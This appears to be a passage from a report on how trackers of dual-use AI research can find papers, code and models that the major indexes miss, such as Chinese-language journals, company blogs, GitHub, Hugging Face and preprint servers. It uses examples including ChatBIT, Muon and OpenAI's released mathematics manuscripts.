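The database is still useful for checking the models it contains. For 77% of them, it records whether people can download the weights, and for 19% it names the base model. It gives training compute for 38% but training cost for only 6%, so a search by cost would miss most models, including most of the expensive ones. If Epoch AI knows only the year of a release, it enters the date as 1 July, which can throw off a calculation of lag by six months.

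Epoch AI built the database to study trends in how AI models have developed, so none of this is really a fault. A model that costs $500 has almost no effect on those trends, though it would be near the top of a list of models ranked by biology capability.

### OpenAlex, Scopus and the Stanford AI Index

OpenAlex is a free index run by a non-profit organisation, and many other trackers depend on it. OpenAlex's *How it's built* describes a system that takes in records continuously. When a publisher releases an article, the publisher registers the title, authors and other details with Crossref, an agency that issues DOIs. OpenAlex collects that record, along with others from PubMed, arXiv, DataCite (which registers DOIs for datasets, software and other items) and thousands of university and national repositories. It compares each record with the works it already holds. A matching record adds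 detail to the existing work, and a record without a match may become a new work.

Borrego and Urbano (2025) counted 271.3 million works in OpenAlex in November 2025, plus an optional 192 million with poorer records. The optional set is more relevant to research outside major venues because it comes from DataCite and institutional repositories. It can include a program or dataset if the author deposits it somewhere that supplies a DOI, such as Zenodo, but most people who upload code don't do this.

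In OpenAlex's main set, 40% of works have no abstract, partly because several large publishers, including Elsevier and IEEE, deposited none with Crossref in 2023 or 2024. IEEE runs one of the four top security conferences, so a filter that reads OpenAlex abstracts could miss the flaw-finding tool if its paper appeared there.

OpenAlex is also unreliable about where authors work, which matters to a tracker that follows particular laboratories. Borrego and Urbano cite a test on a French engineering school in which a search found 93% of the school's publications, but 24% of the results belonged to other institutions. OpenAlex also had trouble with repositories, and could not always tell apart institutions that shared a hosting platform. OpenAlex's *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* (2026) announced corrections to 44 million works. A tracker that filtered by repository before the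 corrections should rerun its searches.

Scopus, which Elsevier launched in 2004, is a subscription database built largely around journals. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, looked up 2,032 leading journals in both databases and found that OpenAlex had more items for 81% of them. Some of the extra items were conference abstracts, book reviews and obituaries, so the difference in actual research is smaller than it looks. In 639 journals where the totals were nearly equal, OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between papers and the 200 German institutions in the study. OpenAlex generally dates an article by the year it first appeared online, while Scopus uses the year of the printed or final issue. OpenAlex's dates are therefore better for measuring how early a tracker could have seen a paper.

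The Stanford AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, relies on other organisations for its publication data. The AI Index (2021) credited Elsevier, arXiv, the British foundation Nesta and Microsoft Academic Graph, among others, for data and advice. Two months after that edition came out, Microsoft announced it would close Academic Graph.

### When a source closes

Microsoft Academic Graph was a free database of research that Microsoft built from web pages indexed by its search engine, Bing, so it could find papers that no publisher had registered, such as a file on a laboratory's own site. Microsoft Research (2021) announced on 4 May 2021 that it would stop updating the database and providing old releases after 31 December. Anyone who already had a copy could keep using it under the licence. Users asked whether they could pay to keep the service running, but Microsoft replied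 that running costs weren't the reason for closing it. The team wanted to apply the technology to business products instead.

Priem, Piwowar and Orr (2022) describe launching OpenAlex as a drop-in replacement for Microsoft's service on the day that service ended, using its data as a starting point. But OpenAlex had told users in advance that it would lack most abstracts, not keep track of new conferences, and cover fewer papers without a DOI. Neylon and Kramer (2021) explained that a full replacement would be difficult because parts of Microsoft's system depended on Bing and some of its content came under licences that others would struggle to renegotiate.

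These losses were tolerable for most users, who wanted journal articles and citation counts, but worse for anyone tracking research outside major venues, because workshop papers and company reports often have no DOI. OpenAlex has since recovered some of the lost coverage by creating works directly from repository records, and Tay describes how an update in November 2025 extended coverage to datasets, software and other research objects. A paper that exists only on a company's website is still much less likely to be included than it was when Bing's crawler searched for papers.

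Papers with Code closed with much less warning. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, report that it launched in 2018 as a volunteer-driven site and was taken over in 2019 by Facebook AI, which promised to keep it neutral, open and free. It disappeared in mid-2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* gives the dates as 24–25 July, although CodeSOTA offers a competing service and may not be neutral. A user named Arnaud reported in a forum post, *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, that his datasets for a biology text-mining challenge had vanished and that he could find no announcement from Papers with Code or from Hugging Face, which was supposed to be taking over.

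López-Moreno and colleagues consider part of the site's contents unrecoverable, particularly the links outsiders had added between papers and independent versions of the code. This may be a little too pessimistic, because Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds about 300,000 links between papers and code. But old links are of limited use for tracking new research, because a tracker needs to know whether working code exists for a paper published this week.

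*Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes a revival of the site, which Niels launched in May while working on Hugging Face's open-source team. After a week it had about 3,000 test results, and its basic record is still thinner than the old site's. But it accepts code repositories, blog posts and bioRxiv papers as well as arXiv papers, and it includes DeepSeek-V4, a model whose report isn't on arXiv. If people keep submitting to it, the new site could be more useful than the old one for finding research in non-standard venues, but it depends heavily on one engineer and his employer's goodwill.

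ETO's documentation, revised the month after Papers with Code closed, still lists it as one of the corpus's five sources. Either the page is out of date or the corpus contains a frozen copy. In both cases, the total number of articles would keep rising because the other four sources still supply new ones, so a user looking only at the total wouldn't notice that one source had stopped. The remaining sources also overlap. OpenAlex takes records from arXiv, so a problem at arXiv would affect the corpus both directly and through OpenAlex.

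OpenAlex could close too. It is funded by grants, donations and paid subscriptions, and Borrego and Urbano think it is unclear whether this funding can last. Its data is in the public domain, so if it closed, anyone could keep the last full copy and build on it, as OpenAlex did with Microsoft's data.

A tracker can guard against the loss of a source with fairly little effort by keeping dated copies of its sources, where the licences allow, and counting the new records from each one every week. If a source's count falls to zero, the tracker should note the date beside its figures. Otherwise, if a website that records links between papers and code closes, readers could take the resulting drop in papers with linked code as a sign that researchers had become more secretive.

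## Research in Chinese and other languages

The free index OpenAlex seems to hold only about a tenth of the articles in China's leading Chinese-language journals, and it labels most of those with the wrong language. Trackers that get their Chinese research from OpenAlex have the same gaps and labeling errors.

### How much of the Chinese literature OpenAlex holds

In *Beyond openness*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) started from the 1,987 periodicals in the 2023 edition of a guide to China's core journals, whose compilation Peking University Library leads. The journals all publish in Chinese and cover every subject from metallurgy to law. In November 2024, the researchers looked up each one in OpenAlex by its ISSN, the number that identifies a periodical. For the journals they found, they compared the number of articles in OpenAlex with the number in Wanfang Data, a large Chinese commercial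 database.

| Subject | Journals in OpenAlex | Share of those journals' articles | Implied share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 734 of 1,987 (37%) | 24% | 9% |
| Industrial technology | 152 of 446 (34%) | 27% | 9% |
| Biological sciences | 31 of 44 (70%) | 31% | 22% |
| Medicine and health | 162 of 253 (64%) | 19% | 12% |

The last column multiplies the two shares, which assumes that the journals missing from OpenAlex publish as many articles on average as the ones it includes. If they publish only half as many, the figure for all subjects rises from 9% to 13%. The search by ISSN also missed about 192,000 articles that OpenAlex holds without a correct ISSN, and adding them raises the 9% to about 10%. Industrial technology is the closest category to AI because the Chinese library classification puts computing there, along with much ordinary engineering.

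The true share is probably well below 9% for new research. More than 94% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex came from Microsoft Academic Graph, its discontinued predecessor, and OpenAlex has added few since. Coverage peaked for articles from around 2010.

One author works at Wanfang, which might benefit if a free competitor looked incomplete. But her job also gave the team access to Wanfang's full database, and the gap is too large for a modest bias to explain.

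The records are often incomplete as well. Only 44% link the article to an institution. Many list only the first author, so a tracker that follows particular laboratories will miss papers where their staff are only later authors.

### How wrong language labels defeat a search

Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, investigated a discrepancy between OpenAlex and two subscription databases, Scopus and Web of Science. In OpenAlex, China's output of English-language papers caught up with that of the United States in 2011 and then fell sharply until 2016. In Scopus and Web of Science, China's output grew steadily over the same years.

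The odd pattern came from the papers in CNKI (China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the country's largest research database, and it disappears if they are left out. CNKI supplied 60–70% of the Chinese papers in the study from 2003 to 2011, but its share fell to 35% in 2014 and to almost nothing in 2016. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI's restrictions on overseas users blocked automated collection, though they admit the evidence is circumstantial.

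Most of these "English-language" papers were not in English. The researchers checked 100 CNKI papers labelled as English from each of seven years and found that 99% were in Chinese. An appendix that adds 36 papers from 2020 puts the figure at 700 out of 736, or 95%. OpenAlex had judged the language from the title and abstract, which CNKI often provides in English.

A tracker looking for Chinese-language papers on predicting how viruses escape immunity might set OpenAlex's language filter to Chinese. In the sample Zhang and colleagues studied, OpenAlex labelled 5% of the articles as Chinese and 92% as English, so the filter would exclude nearly all of them.

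OpenAlex keeps only one title per article, and it may be the English one, so searching for Chinese keywords can miss Chinese articles even with the filter removed. English keywords can find such an article, but the tracker will treat it as an English paper and not send it for translation. Software that searches the full text for English terms will find almost nothing in the Chinese text.

OpenAlex has since improved its language detection, but a paper can't be identified as Chinese-language from an English title alone. Looking for CNKI's address in the record's link is safer than relying on the language label. Zheng and colleagues suggest this method for excluding such papers, but it works just as well for finding them.

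### Foreign access to Chinese databases

CNKI holds over 90% of scholarly publications in China, according to an estimate in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). The Society for Chinese Studies Librarians' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) explains that China's internet regulator imposed new requirements on CNKI in March 2023. From 1 April many foreign subscribers could no longer download theses, conference proceedings, patents or statistics. The official reason was a security review under China's rules on sending data abroad.

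The restrictions were narrower than some headlines implied: CNKI's main journal database stayed open, as South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing* noted. The effects also varied by subscriber. Hong Kong Baptist University Library told its readers in *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023) that they would keep access to theses. The library expected the suspension to last three to six months, but most of the material took about a year to return. *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), from East View, CNKI's distributor in North America and Britain, lists theses and conference proceedings as available again by April 2024, but does not list patents as restored.

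ETO, the Georgetown observatory, reports a more lasting loss. It says earlier versions of its corpus covered journals based in China better, but it and many other organisations outside the country can no longer access those sources. It blames Chinese policies but doesn't name the sources or say when it lost access. Since library users could still read CNKI's journals, ETO's problem was probably getting data in bulk, which a corpus needs. ETO calls Chinese the second most common language in academic publishing, yet its corpus has more titles in Japanese than in Chinese.

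### Which AI research stays in Chinese

Chinese scientific journals published about 997,300 articles in Chinese in 2023, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in the journals of the Science Citation Index, an international database. These figures, which Zhang and colleagues take from an official Chinese report, cover the natural sciences and overstate the problem for AI. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek describe their models in English, and Chinese university groups submit papers to the same conferences as researchers elsewhere. If the invented training method in the earlier example came from a Beijing laboratory, its first description would probably be in English.

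More of the applied and military work is published in Chinese. *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), from a university of the People's Armed Police, surveys the military uses of large models. *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from an institute of a state-owned missile company, describes training a Chinese language model called GLM to pick out names, relations and events from open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material. Both papers are in Chinese with English abstracts.

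Theses are another important source because they often describe methods and failed attempts in more detail than a journal article has room for. *Research on Tactical Decision-Making Models for Coordinated Squadron-Based Intelligent Aerial Combat* (Zhou, 2024) is a master's thesis from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The university classed it as public, and Zhou has posted it on a personal website.

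Most of this work applies existing methods to a new task. People tracking only new capabilities may not lose much by skipping it, but those tracking who is adapting open models, and for what, need the Chinese sources. Biology falls between these two cases because the watch-list entry on immune escape includes laboratory datasets, and one could well appear only in a Chinese journal or thesis.

### The Llama case

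On 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters that researchers with military links had adapted a version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, to create ChatBIT (*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). Cheung published a longer analysis of this and similar work the same day (*PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, 2024).

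The original paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), describes how the team built a military dataset from about 100,000 dialogue records collected online, then trained Meta's Llama model further on it to produce ChatBIT. They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another Llama-based model, using four scores that measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher.

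The paper's month of publication is uncertain because the journal's record gives only the issue, the third of 2024. Pomfret and Pang date it to June, which would fit a journal with six issues a year. Cheung's notes give "March 2024. 3.", apparently a misreading of the issue number. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* also gives June, but it cites Reuters and so doesn't independently confirm the date. If June is right, the paper had been out for four to five months before the press reported it.

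The lag varied among the other papers in Cheung's notes. One on jamming enemy radar, by researchers at a state-owned aircraft manufacturer, is dated October 2024, so it was a month old at most. A paper on police use of large models had come out in June, and one on a military model called Aiwu in May. The lag seems to have depended mainly on when somebody looked. This lag covers only public reporting, and government analysts may have read the papers earlier.

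The ChatBIT paper's record has an English title and abstract, and the abstract names both ChatBIT and LLaMA-13B. A regular English search of the right Chinese catalogue could therefore have found it as soon as the record went up. A tracker using an index that lists only first authors might still have missed the military connection, because the first author works at a civilian university, the Beijing Institute of Technology. The two authors from the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body, are listed fourth and fifth.

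The original also corrects some details in the reporting. Pomfret and Pang call the base model Llama 2, but the abstract names LLaMA-13B, and the February 2023 release date they give is the first Llama's. They also say that the researchers didn't explain how they defined performance, but the abstract names all four scores.

Cheung describes ChatBIT as apparently powerful, which seems to overstate a lead of two or three points over an older model. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that such a small dataset could achieve much. The paper is better evidence of military interest in open models than of a dangerous new capability, so the delay probably did little harm. Meta said the use broke its rules, but even with an earlier warning, it couldn't have taken back a model that people had already downloaded.

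### Ways to reach Chinese research, and what they cost

**Licensed access** makes the biggest difference to coverage. CNKI indexes 1,979 of the 1,987 core journals and a rival, VIP, indexes 1,968, while OpenAlex has 734. Libraries can share the expense, as the University of California's campuses do through the California Digital Library. Fees can be a problem even for rich institutions. Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences stopped subscribing because of steep price increases, according to *CNKI*, a weak source because it is a copy of a Wikipedia article.

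A subscriber can also lose access quickly. HKBU Library posted its notice only nine days before the 2023 suspension. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* describes how China scholars have long made a habit of immediately downloading anything that might be useful. A tracker should also download the papers it flags immediately, within the terms of its licence. Those terms may well prohibit copying the whole database, so automated screening could need a separate agreement.

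**Native-language search terms** require far fewer resources, but someone who knows both the language and the field has to choose them. A literal translation of an English watch list can miss the words Chinese authors use.

| Chinese term | Literal meaning | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 大模型 | Large model | The review by Gao and colleagues, whose English title has "foundation model" |
| 大语言模型 | Large language model | The ChatBIT paper |
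| 开源情报 | Open-source intelligence | The ChatBIT paper and Zhao and colleagues |
| 智能空战 | Intelligent air combat | Zhou's thesis |

The usual literal translation of "foundation model" is 基础模型, but a search for that term would miss the title of the review by Gao and colleagues. A search for the exact string 大模型 finds their review but misses the title of the ChatBIT paper, because 大语言模型 has two extra characters in the middle. The list of search terms needs regular updating as the vocabulary changes.

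Translating a whole corpus was too expensive for ETO, but a year of Chinese-language science articles is only about 0.4% of that corpus, which works out to about 19,000 articles a week. A tracker interested in a few fields would need to translate far fewer, and many already have English titles. Machine translation is good enough for a first pass, but it can garble technical terms, so a Chinese reader should check any paper the tracker intends to warn people about.

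**Local partners** can provide access that outsiders can't buy. *Beyond openness* depended on a co-author at Wanfang. But a partner in China has to follow Chinese law on sending data abroad, and may have to stop at short notice. Work on military topics could put the partner at serious personal risk, so these partnerships are better suited to measuring coverage or following civilian biology. Hong Kong institutions may be easier to work with if they keep wider access, as Hong Kong Baptist University did in 2023.

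A small tracking project would probably do best to start by searching free catalogues and journal websites with Chinese terms. Several of these sites carry English abstracts or full text. The project could then pay for access to theses, which are harder to find elsewhere. Neither step requires permission from anyone in China, but CNKI can withdraw the theses again.

### Other languages

There is less evidence for other languages. Zheng and colleagues also checked papers from France, South Korea and Indonesia that OpenAlex labelled as English, sampling 200 per country for each of five years. Few of the French and South Korean papers were in another language, but a relatively high proportion of the Indonesian ones were. This tests only the labels on papers already in OpenAlex, so it can't show how many French or Korean papers are missing.

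For Russia, the researchers found that the number of papers in OpenAlex relative to Web of Science was inconsistent, but they didn't compare either with a Russian database. OpenAlex takes some of its Japanese records from J-GLOBAL, a Japanese platform that may list the same Chinese article in both English and Japanese, so one paper can appear twice without either version being in Chinese.

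## Company sites, code repositories, model hubs and forums

Chinese journal articles are hard to find in the main indexes, and blog posts, programs and model weights are harder still because most of them aren't articles. ETO collects works from "journals, preprint servers, or similar venues", so its corpus leaves out company blog posts, even widely read ones.

Indexes also rely on identifiers, abstracts, and authors' names and employers, which much of this work lacks. An upload to a model hub may have only a username, a two-line description and several gigabytes of model weights.

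Ordinary papers can lack these details too. ETO has no author for 21% of its articles. It labels an employer as a company, university or government body only if the employer appears in ROR, a public register of research organisations. A search for company research can therefore miss an ordinary paper from a start-up that isn't in the register.

A tracker can collect much of the missing material itself, but each kind of place needs a different method.

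### Company sites

A post on a company's research page usually has a title and a date but rarely a permanent identifier, and the company may be the only named author. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, posted on 6 October 2026, lists its author as "OpenAI". A tracker that follows individual scientists from one employer to the next can't use posts that don't name them.

The simplest way to collect research published on company sites is to keep a list of research pages, perhaps a hundred, and have a program visit each one every day. Some sites, including OpenAI's, offer a feed, which is a list of new posts that software can read. If there is no feed, the program can save the page and compare it with the previous day's copy. It should compare only the links, or every new banner or menu will set off an alert.

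Feeds can be incomplete. A company may announce a product in its feed but link to the PDF of the technical report only from the product page. Someone should therefore compare each feed with the site every few months.

Watching a list of company sites also misses research from companies that aren't on it. New laboratories are a particular problem because they may publish their first important result before anyone thinks to add them. A tracker can reduce the delay by adding a company when well-known researchers join it, or when a paper already in the collection links to its site.

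### Code repositories

GitHub, the largest host of public code, lets programs search for repositories by keyword, topic label and creation date. Each search returns at most 1,000 results, so a tracker has to split a broad search by creation date, for example into one search per day.

These searches mostly match the repository's name, its short description and its README, the introductory page that the owner writes. Many READMEs explain how to install the program but barely mention what it does. The exploit-writing program in the invented example of ten papers might be labelled a "security research toolkit", like thousands of harmless programs. A search for "exploit" would miss it, and a search for "security" would return far too many results.

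Watching accounts is often more productive than searching for keywords. The tracker can list the accounts of laboratories and authors already in its collection, then check them for new repositories. GitHub also has feeds for new versions of a program, which are useful because a harmless first version may gain a worrying feature later.

Neither a GitHub repository's creation date nor the dates in its log of changes prove when outsiders could first see the code. GitHub sets the creation date, but the owner may have kept the repository private for months afterwards. The dates in the log come from the programmer's computer, and anyone can alter them.

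### Model hubs

Hugging Face, the largest model hub, has an interface that returns a model's labels, upload date and number of downloads. It also returns the base model if the uploader has filled in the right field. A tracker can search every week for new models whose listed base is an open protein model on its watch list.

This works well for people who want others to find their work. Someone who has stripped out a model's safeguards can leave the field blank or give the model an unrelated name. Comparing its weights with those of other models may still show where it came from, since further training usually changes most of them only slightly. But the tracker would have to download very large files and know which models to compare, so comparing weights is more practical for checking a suspicious model than for searching a whole hub.

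The biological models are still few enough for people to check. The survey that Hanke and colleagues cite covered more than 1,100 of them, and a small team could look for new versions of each one every few months. Modified language models are much harder to check. Many uploads are only compressed copies of other uploads, so a raw count greatly exaggerates how many different models exist. A count based on labels is too low because it leaves out models whose uploaders didn't label them.

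Download figures help analysts decide which models to look at first, but they don't show how many people use a model, because one company's servers may download the same file every night. A low figure isn't very reassuring either, because a single capable user can do harm with a dangerous model.

A hub's owner can change what the interface returns, limit how often programs may use it, or start charging. Saving the weekly list of models protects past records but not future access. For a model of concern, the tracker should also save the model card and the files' hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so the tracker can recognise the model if someone uploads the same files elsewhere. The tracker usually shouldn't keep the weights, because that creates another dangerous copy to guard.

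### Forums and social media

Forum posts have no abstracts and often don't give the author's real name, but some are useful technical sources. The pseudonymous blogger chizkidd (2026) posted handwritten notes to X about a training method, then turned them into a long article. Anyone building an index would struggle to connect chizkidd with anything the same person had published under a real name.

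A tracker can't read every forum, and the platforms' terms may well prohibit bulk copying. It can follow a short list of technical accounts and otherwise rely on links from papers, repositories and company posts. This will miss methods that people discuss only in a private chat group or a small forum. Collecting much more would start to look like monitoring people rather than tracking research, so a tracker should save only the technical post, not the rest of the person's account.

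### Dated copies

Pages in all these places can change or disappear, so the tracker should save a copy of each page as soon as it finds it and also submit it to a public archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The tracker's own copy is easier to search, but outsiders have more reason to trust the public one.

An archive's earliest copy of a page shows only that the page was public by that date. If the archive first saved a page on 10 May and the page is dated 2 May, it probably went up between those dates, though the author could have backdated it. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code based in France, keeps copies of repositories along with their logs. Other people's copies of a repository, known as forks, often survive on GitHub after the owner deletes the original.

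### Muon, from a blog post to Kimi K2

Muon, an optimiser invented by Keller Jordan, began almost entirely outside the indexes. An optimiser is the part of the training software that calculates how to change a model's weights after each batch of data. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts the size of the change separately for each weight, while Muon works on the whole grid of weights in a layer.

Muon first takes a running average of the recent suggested changes to the grid, which is a matrix *M*. Any such matrix can be split into three parts:

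*M* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

*U* and *V* hold the directions of change, and Σ holds the size of the change in each direction. The change tends to be much larger in a few directions than in the rest. Muon drops Σ and uses approximately *U* *V*ᵀ, which makes the change about equally large in every direction. It computes this approximation with a short series of multiplications, called a Newton–Schulz iteration, because splitting the matrix exactly would be slow.

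Jordan released the code for *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) as part of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to the repository, the method improved the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 1.35. A blog post explained how the method worked.

| When | What appeared | Where | Would an index of articles include it? |
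|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Muon's code and description | Code repository and personal blog | No |
| February 2025 | A paper on training larger models with Muon | arXiv | Yes, probably within a week or two |
| Later in 2025 | Kimi K2, trained with a modified Muon | Model hub and company site | Only through papers about the model |
| October 2025 | *NorMuon*, a paper proposing a further improvement | arXiv | Yes |

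The February paper came from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Another blogger, calwoo, names Jingyuan Liu and Jianlin Su in study notes as the paper's first two authors. Moonshot then developed a version of Muon called MuonClip for Kimi K2. NVIDIA, whose chips most large developers use, has since added Muon support to its training software and names GLM-5, another leading open model, among those trained with Muon.

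An index would therefore have picked up Moonshot's paper in February 2025, but it would still have had no record of Muon itself. The delay is harder to measure because the citation that Jordan and colleagues suggest gives only a web address and the year. A tracker that enters 1 July when it knows only the year, as Epoch AI does, would calculate a lag of seven or eight months. The blog post seems to have gone up late in 2024, so the actual lag is more likely a few months. The repository's log and the earliest archived copies could narrow it down.

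Muon is a very general method, so it wouldn't belong on a main list of dual-use research. It could go on the shorter list of general methods adopted by the developer of a leading open model. Checking the index would have been early enough for that list, because Moonshot's paper came out before Kimi K2. Anyone who wanted to assess Muon before a large developer adopted it would have had to read the blog.

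That reader would have had only modest evidence, because the result came from a very small model. A public speed contest is better evidence than most, since rivals have good reason to tune the older methods well. Even so, it would have been reasonable in 2024 to note Muon and wait for stronger evidence.

### Following links backwards

Indexes miss Muon's blog post, but papers cite it. *NorMuon* (2025) cites it as "Jordan et al., 2024b", and a person reading the paper can find the page in seconds. ETO's software can't link the citation to the post, because it links references only to articles that already have a record in its corpus, and the post has none.

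A tracker can recover such references if it has the full text, which arXiv and Semantic Scholar supply for many papers:

1. Take each new paper that passes the watch-list filter.
2. Extract every web address from its references and footnotes, and set aside those that lead to a DOI or an arXiv paper.
3. Tidy the remaining addresses so that two versions of the same link count as one.
4. Count how many separate research groups cite each address.
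5. Have someone read any page that at least three groups cite, or that even one paper of serious concern relies on.

The threshold of three is arbitrary, and a tracker with more staff could lower it. Most of the links will lead to ordinary software, datasets and news stories, so the tracker needs a list of common addresses to ignore.

This method is good at finding work that has proved useful, but it is too slow to give early warning. The link doesn't exist until somebody has read the blog post, used its technique, and written and posted a paper.

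Following links between non-standard venues can be faster. The Muon repository lists some groups that have used the method, along with blog posts by Su and by Muon co-author Jeremy Bernstein. It also lists Su's explanation of why Moonshot chose Muon, which chizkidd describes as an article on X. None of these is likely to be in an index.

Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, a post on the AI company's own site, continues this line of research by proposing a version of Muon that keeps the weights within certain mathematical limits. It credits earlier work by Su and by Franz Louis Cesista, another co-author of Muon. A program that starts from the Muon repository and follows links from each page it finds could reach much of this work before a paper cites it. It should stop after two or three steps, or it will collect a large part of the web.

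### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They are pure mathematics, not dual-use research, but the release shows how a company can publish in bulk without a journal, a conference or a preprint server. arXiv receives about 24,000 submissions a month, or roughly 800 a day, so OpenAI released almost a day's worth at once.

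OpenAI announced the work on its own site but put the manuscripts in a GitHub repository. It had described an earlier set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on the site itself. A program that reads only the site's feed would have recorded the October release as a single post. To find the manuscripts, it would have had to follow the link to GitHub and list the files there.

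The number of results depends on how a tracker counts them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. A tracker that counts every manuscript as a paper would show a sudden jump in mathematical research, nearly twice as large as the jump it would show if it counted families.

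Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a wrong sign in a proof and adds that OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts. Someone who first collected the manuscripts on 8 October would have 719. The loss is small in this case because the repository, unlike an ordinary company page, keeps a history of corrections and withdrawals.

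Nobody outside OpenAI had refereed its collection of AI mathematical work before it came out. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the ones without a Lean version. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. A tracker should record that such work exists without treating its results as established.

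OpenAI's choice of GitHub was also a little at odds with the advice of an independent group it consulted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group's recommendations included prompt release through traditional academic channels, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Engadget also says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, but OpenAI claims only that the group advised it on how to release them. OpenAI is still looking at alternatives hosted by the mathematical community, so the manuscripts may yet reach an index, possibly with a date well after 6 October.

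### arXiv's tighter rules

In 2025 and 2026 arXiv made it harder to post papers, largely because it was receiving so many poor or fraudulent ones. The new rules could send more research to places that trackers don't watch, but the effect will depend on the rule.

The first change came on 31 October 2025. *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's notice to computer scientists, requires review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv as reporting a major increase in submissions in all categories, especially computer science. The rule doesn't apply to papers with new methods or results, so it should hide very little dual-use research directly. It may hinder tracking indirectly, because trackers such as Epoch AI use literature reviews to find models they have missed,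 and those reviews will now reach arXiv later.

The endorsement rule matters more. To endorse a newcomer's paper, an established author confirms that it is suitable for the field, which doesn't involve checking the results. Before 2026, first-time authors could normally skip this step if they had an email address from a university or research institute. That changed on 21 January 2026, according to arXiv's *latest news* page. The new rule requires endorsement for anyone who hasn't posted before in the arXiv section they're submitting to, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

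That summary is slightly too strict, at least for mathematics. Under the rules in *Math Endorsement*, people may still get automatic endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. The rule is therefore unlikely to hinder a large AI laboratory, where many staff have posted before. It is hardest on people who work alone and know no established authors, and some may post their papers on a personal site or in a code repository instead.

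Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has also required every paper to be in English or to include a full English translation. Physics Today (2026) reports that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks, which arXiv's administrators called a record. The rule helps trackers because English-language classifiers can now process every new arXiv paper. But authors who refuse to translate may move to national servers, where those classifiers are much less useful.

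Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported the latest change in May, when arXiv said it would ban authors for a year if their papers contained made-up references or other obvious signs of text copied from a language model without checking. CERN Courier (2026) adds that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Most of the excluded papers will probably not matter to someone tracking dual-use research, but a careless author can still have a working method and would have to post it elsewhere during the ban.

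Researchers can post work outside the major venues on several sites. Zenodo, a general research archive, takes almost any kind of file. It hosts *Open Letter* (2026), in which an independent researcher complains that arXiv's endorsement system disadvantages people outside institutions. Another server, aiXiv, accepts work written by language models. Cohen, who helped write the AI policy of the social-science server SocArXiv, is happy for some papers to go there.

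One letter is very weak evidence of a wider move, and the rules can't explain cases like Muon, which was published on a blog before any of them took effect. Where a paper is posted also matters, since OpenAlex can find a paper on Zenodo but probably not one on a personal site. Searching every preprint server at once is still difficult, and Information Today considers Google Scholar only a partial solution.

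A tracker can check for a shift by recording where each relevant item first appeared and whether its authors had posted on arXiv before. If the number of newcomers falls on arXiv after January 2026 and rises on Zenodo and personal sites, the endorsement rule is a likely cause. The tracker has to search Zenodo and personal sites the same way before and after the change, because a search that begins only in 2026 would make the rise look larger than it was.

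## Research that is withheld or published late

Searches of company sites, repositories and model hubs find only public research. A company may keep a method secret to protect its business, or delay a paper by some months. A government may classify the work. AI systems inside a company may also produce results that nobody writes up. A tracker can sometimes tell that such research exists, but seldom how much of it there is.

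### Secrecy and delay at companies

Most of the public evidence of deliberate delay concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that current and former researchers had described stricter rules on what they could publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, including its description of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the laboratory releasing its Transformer research today.

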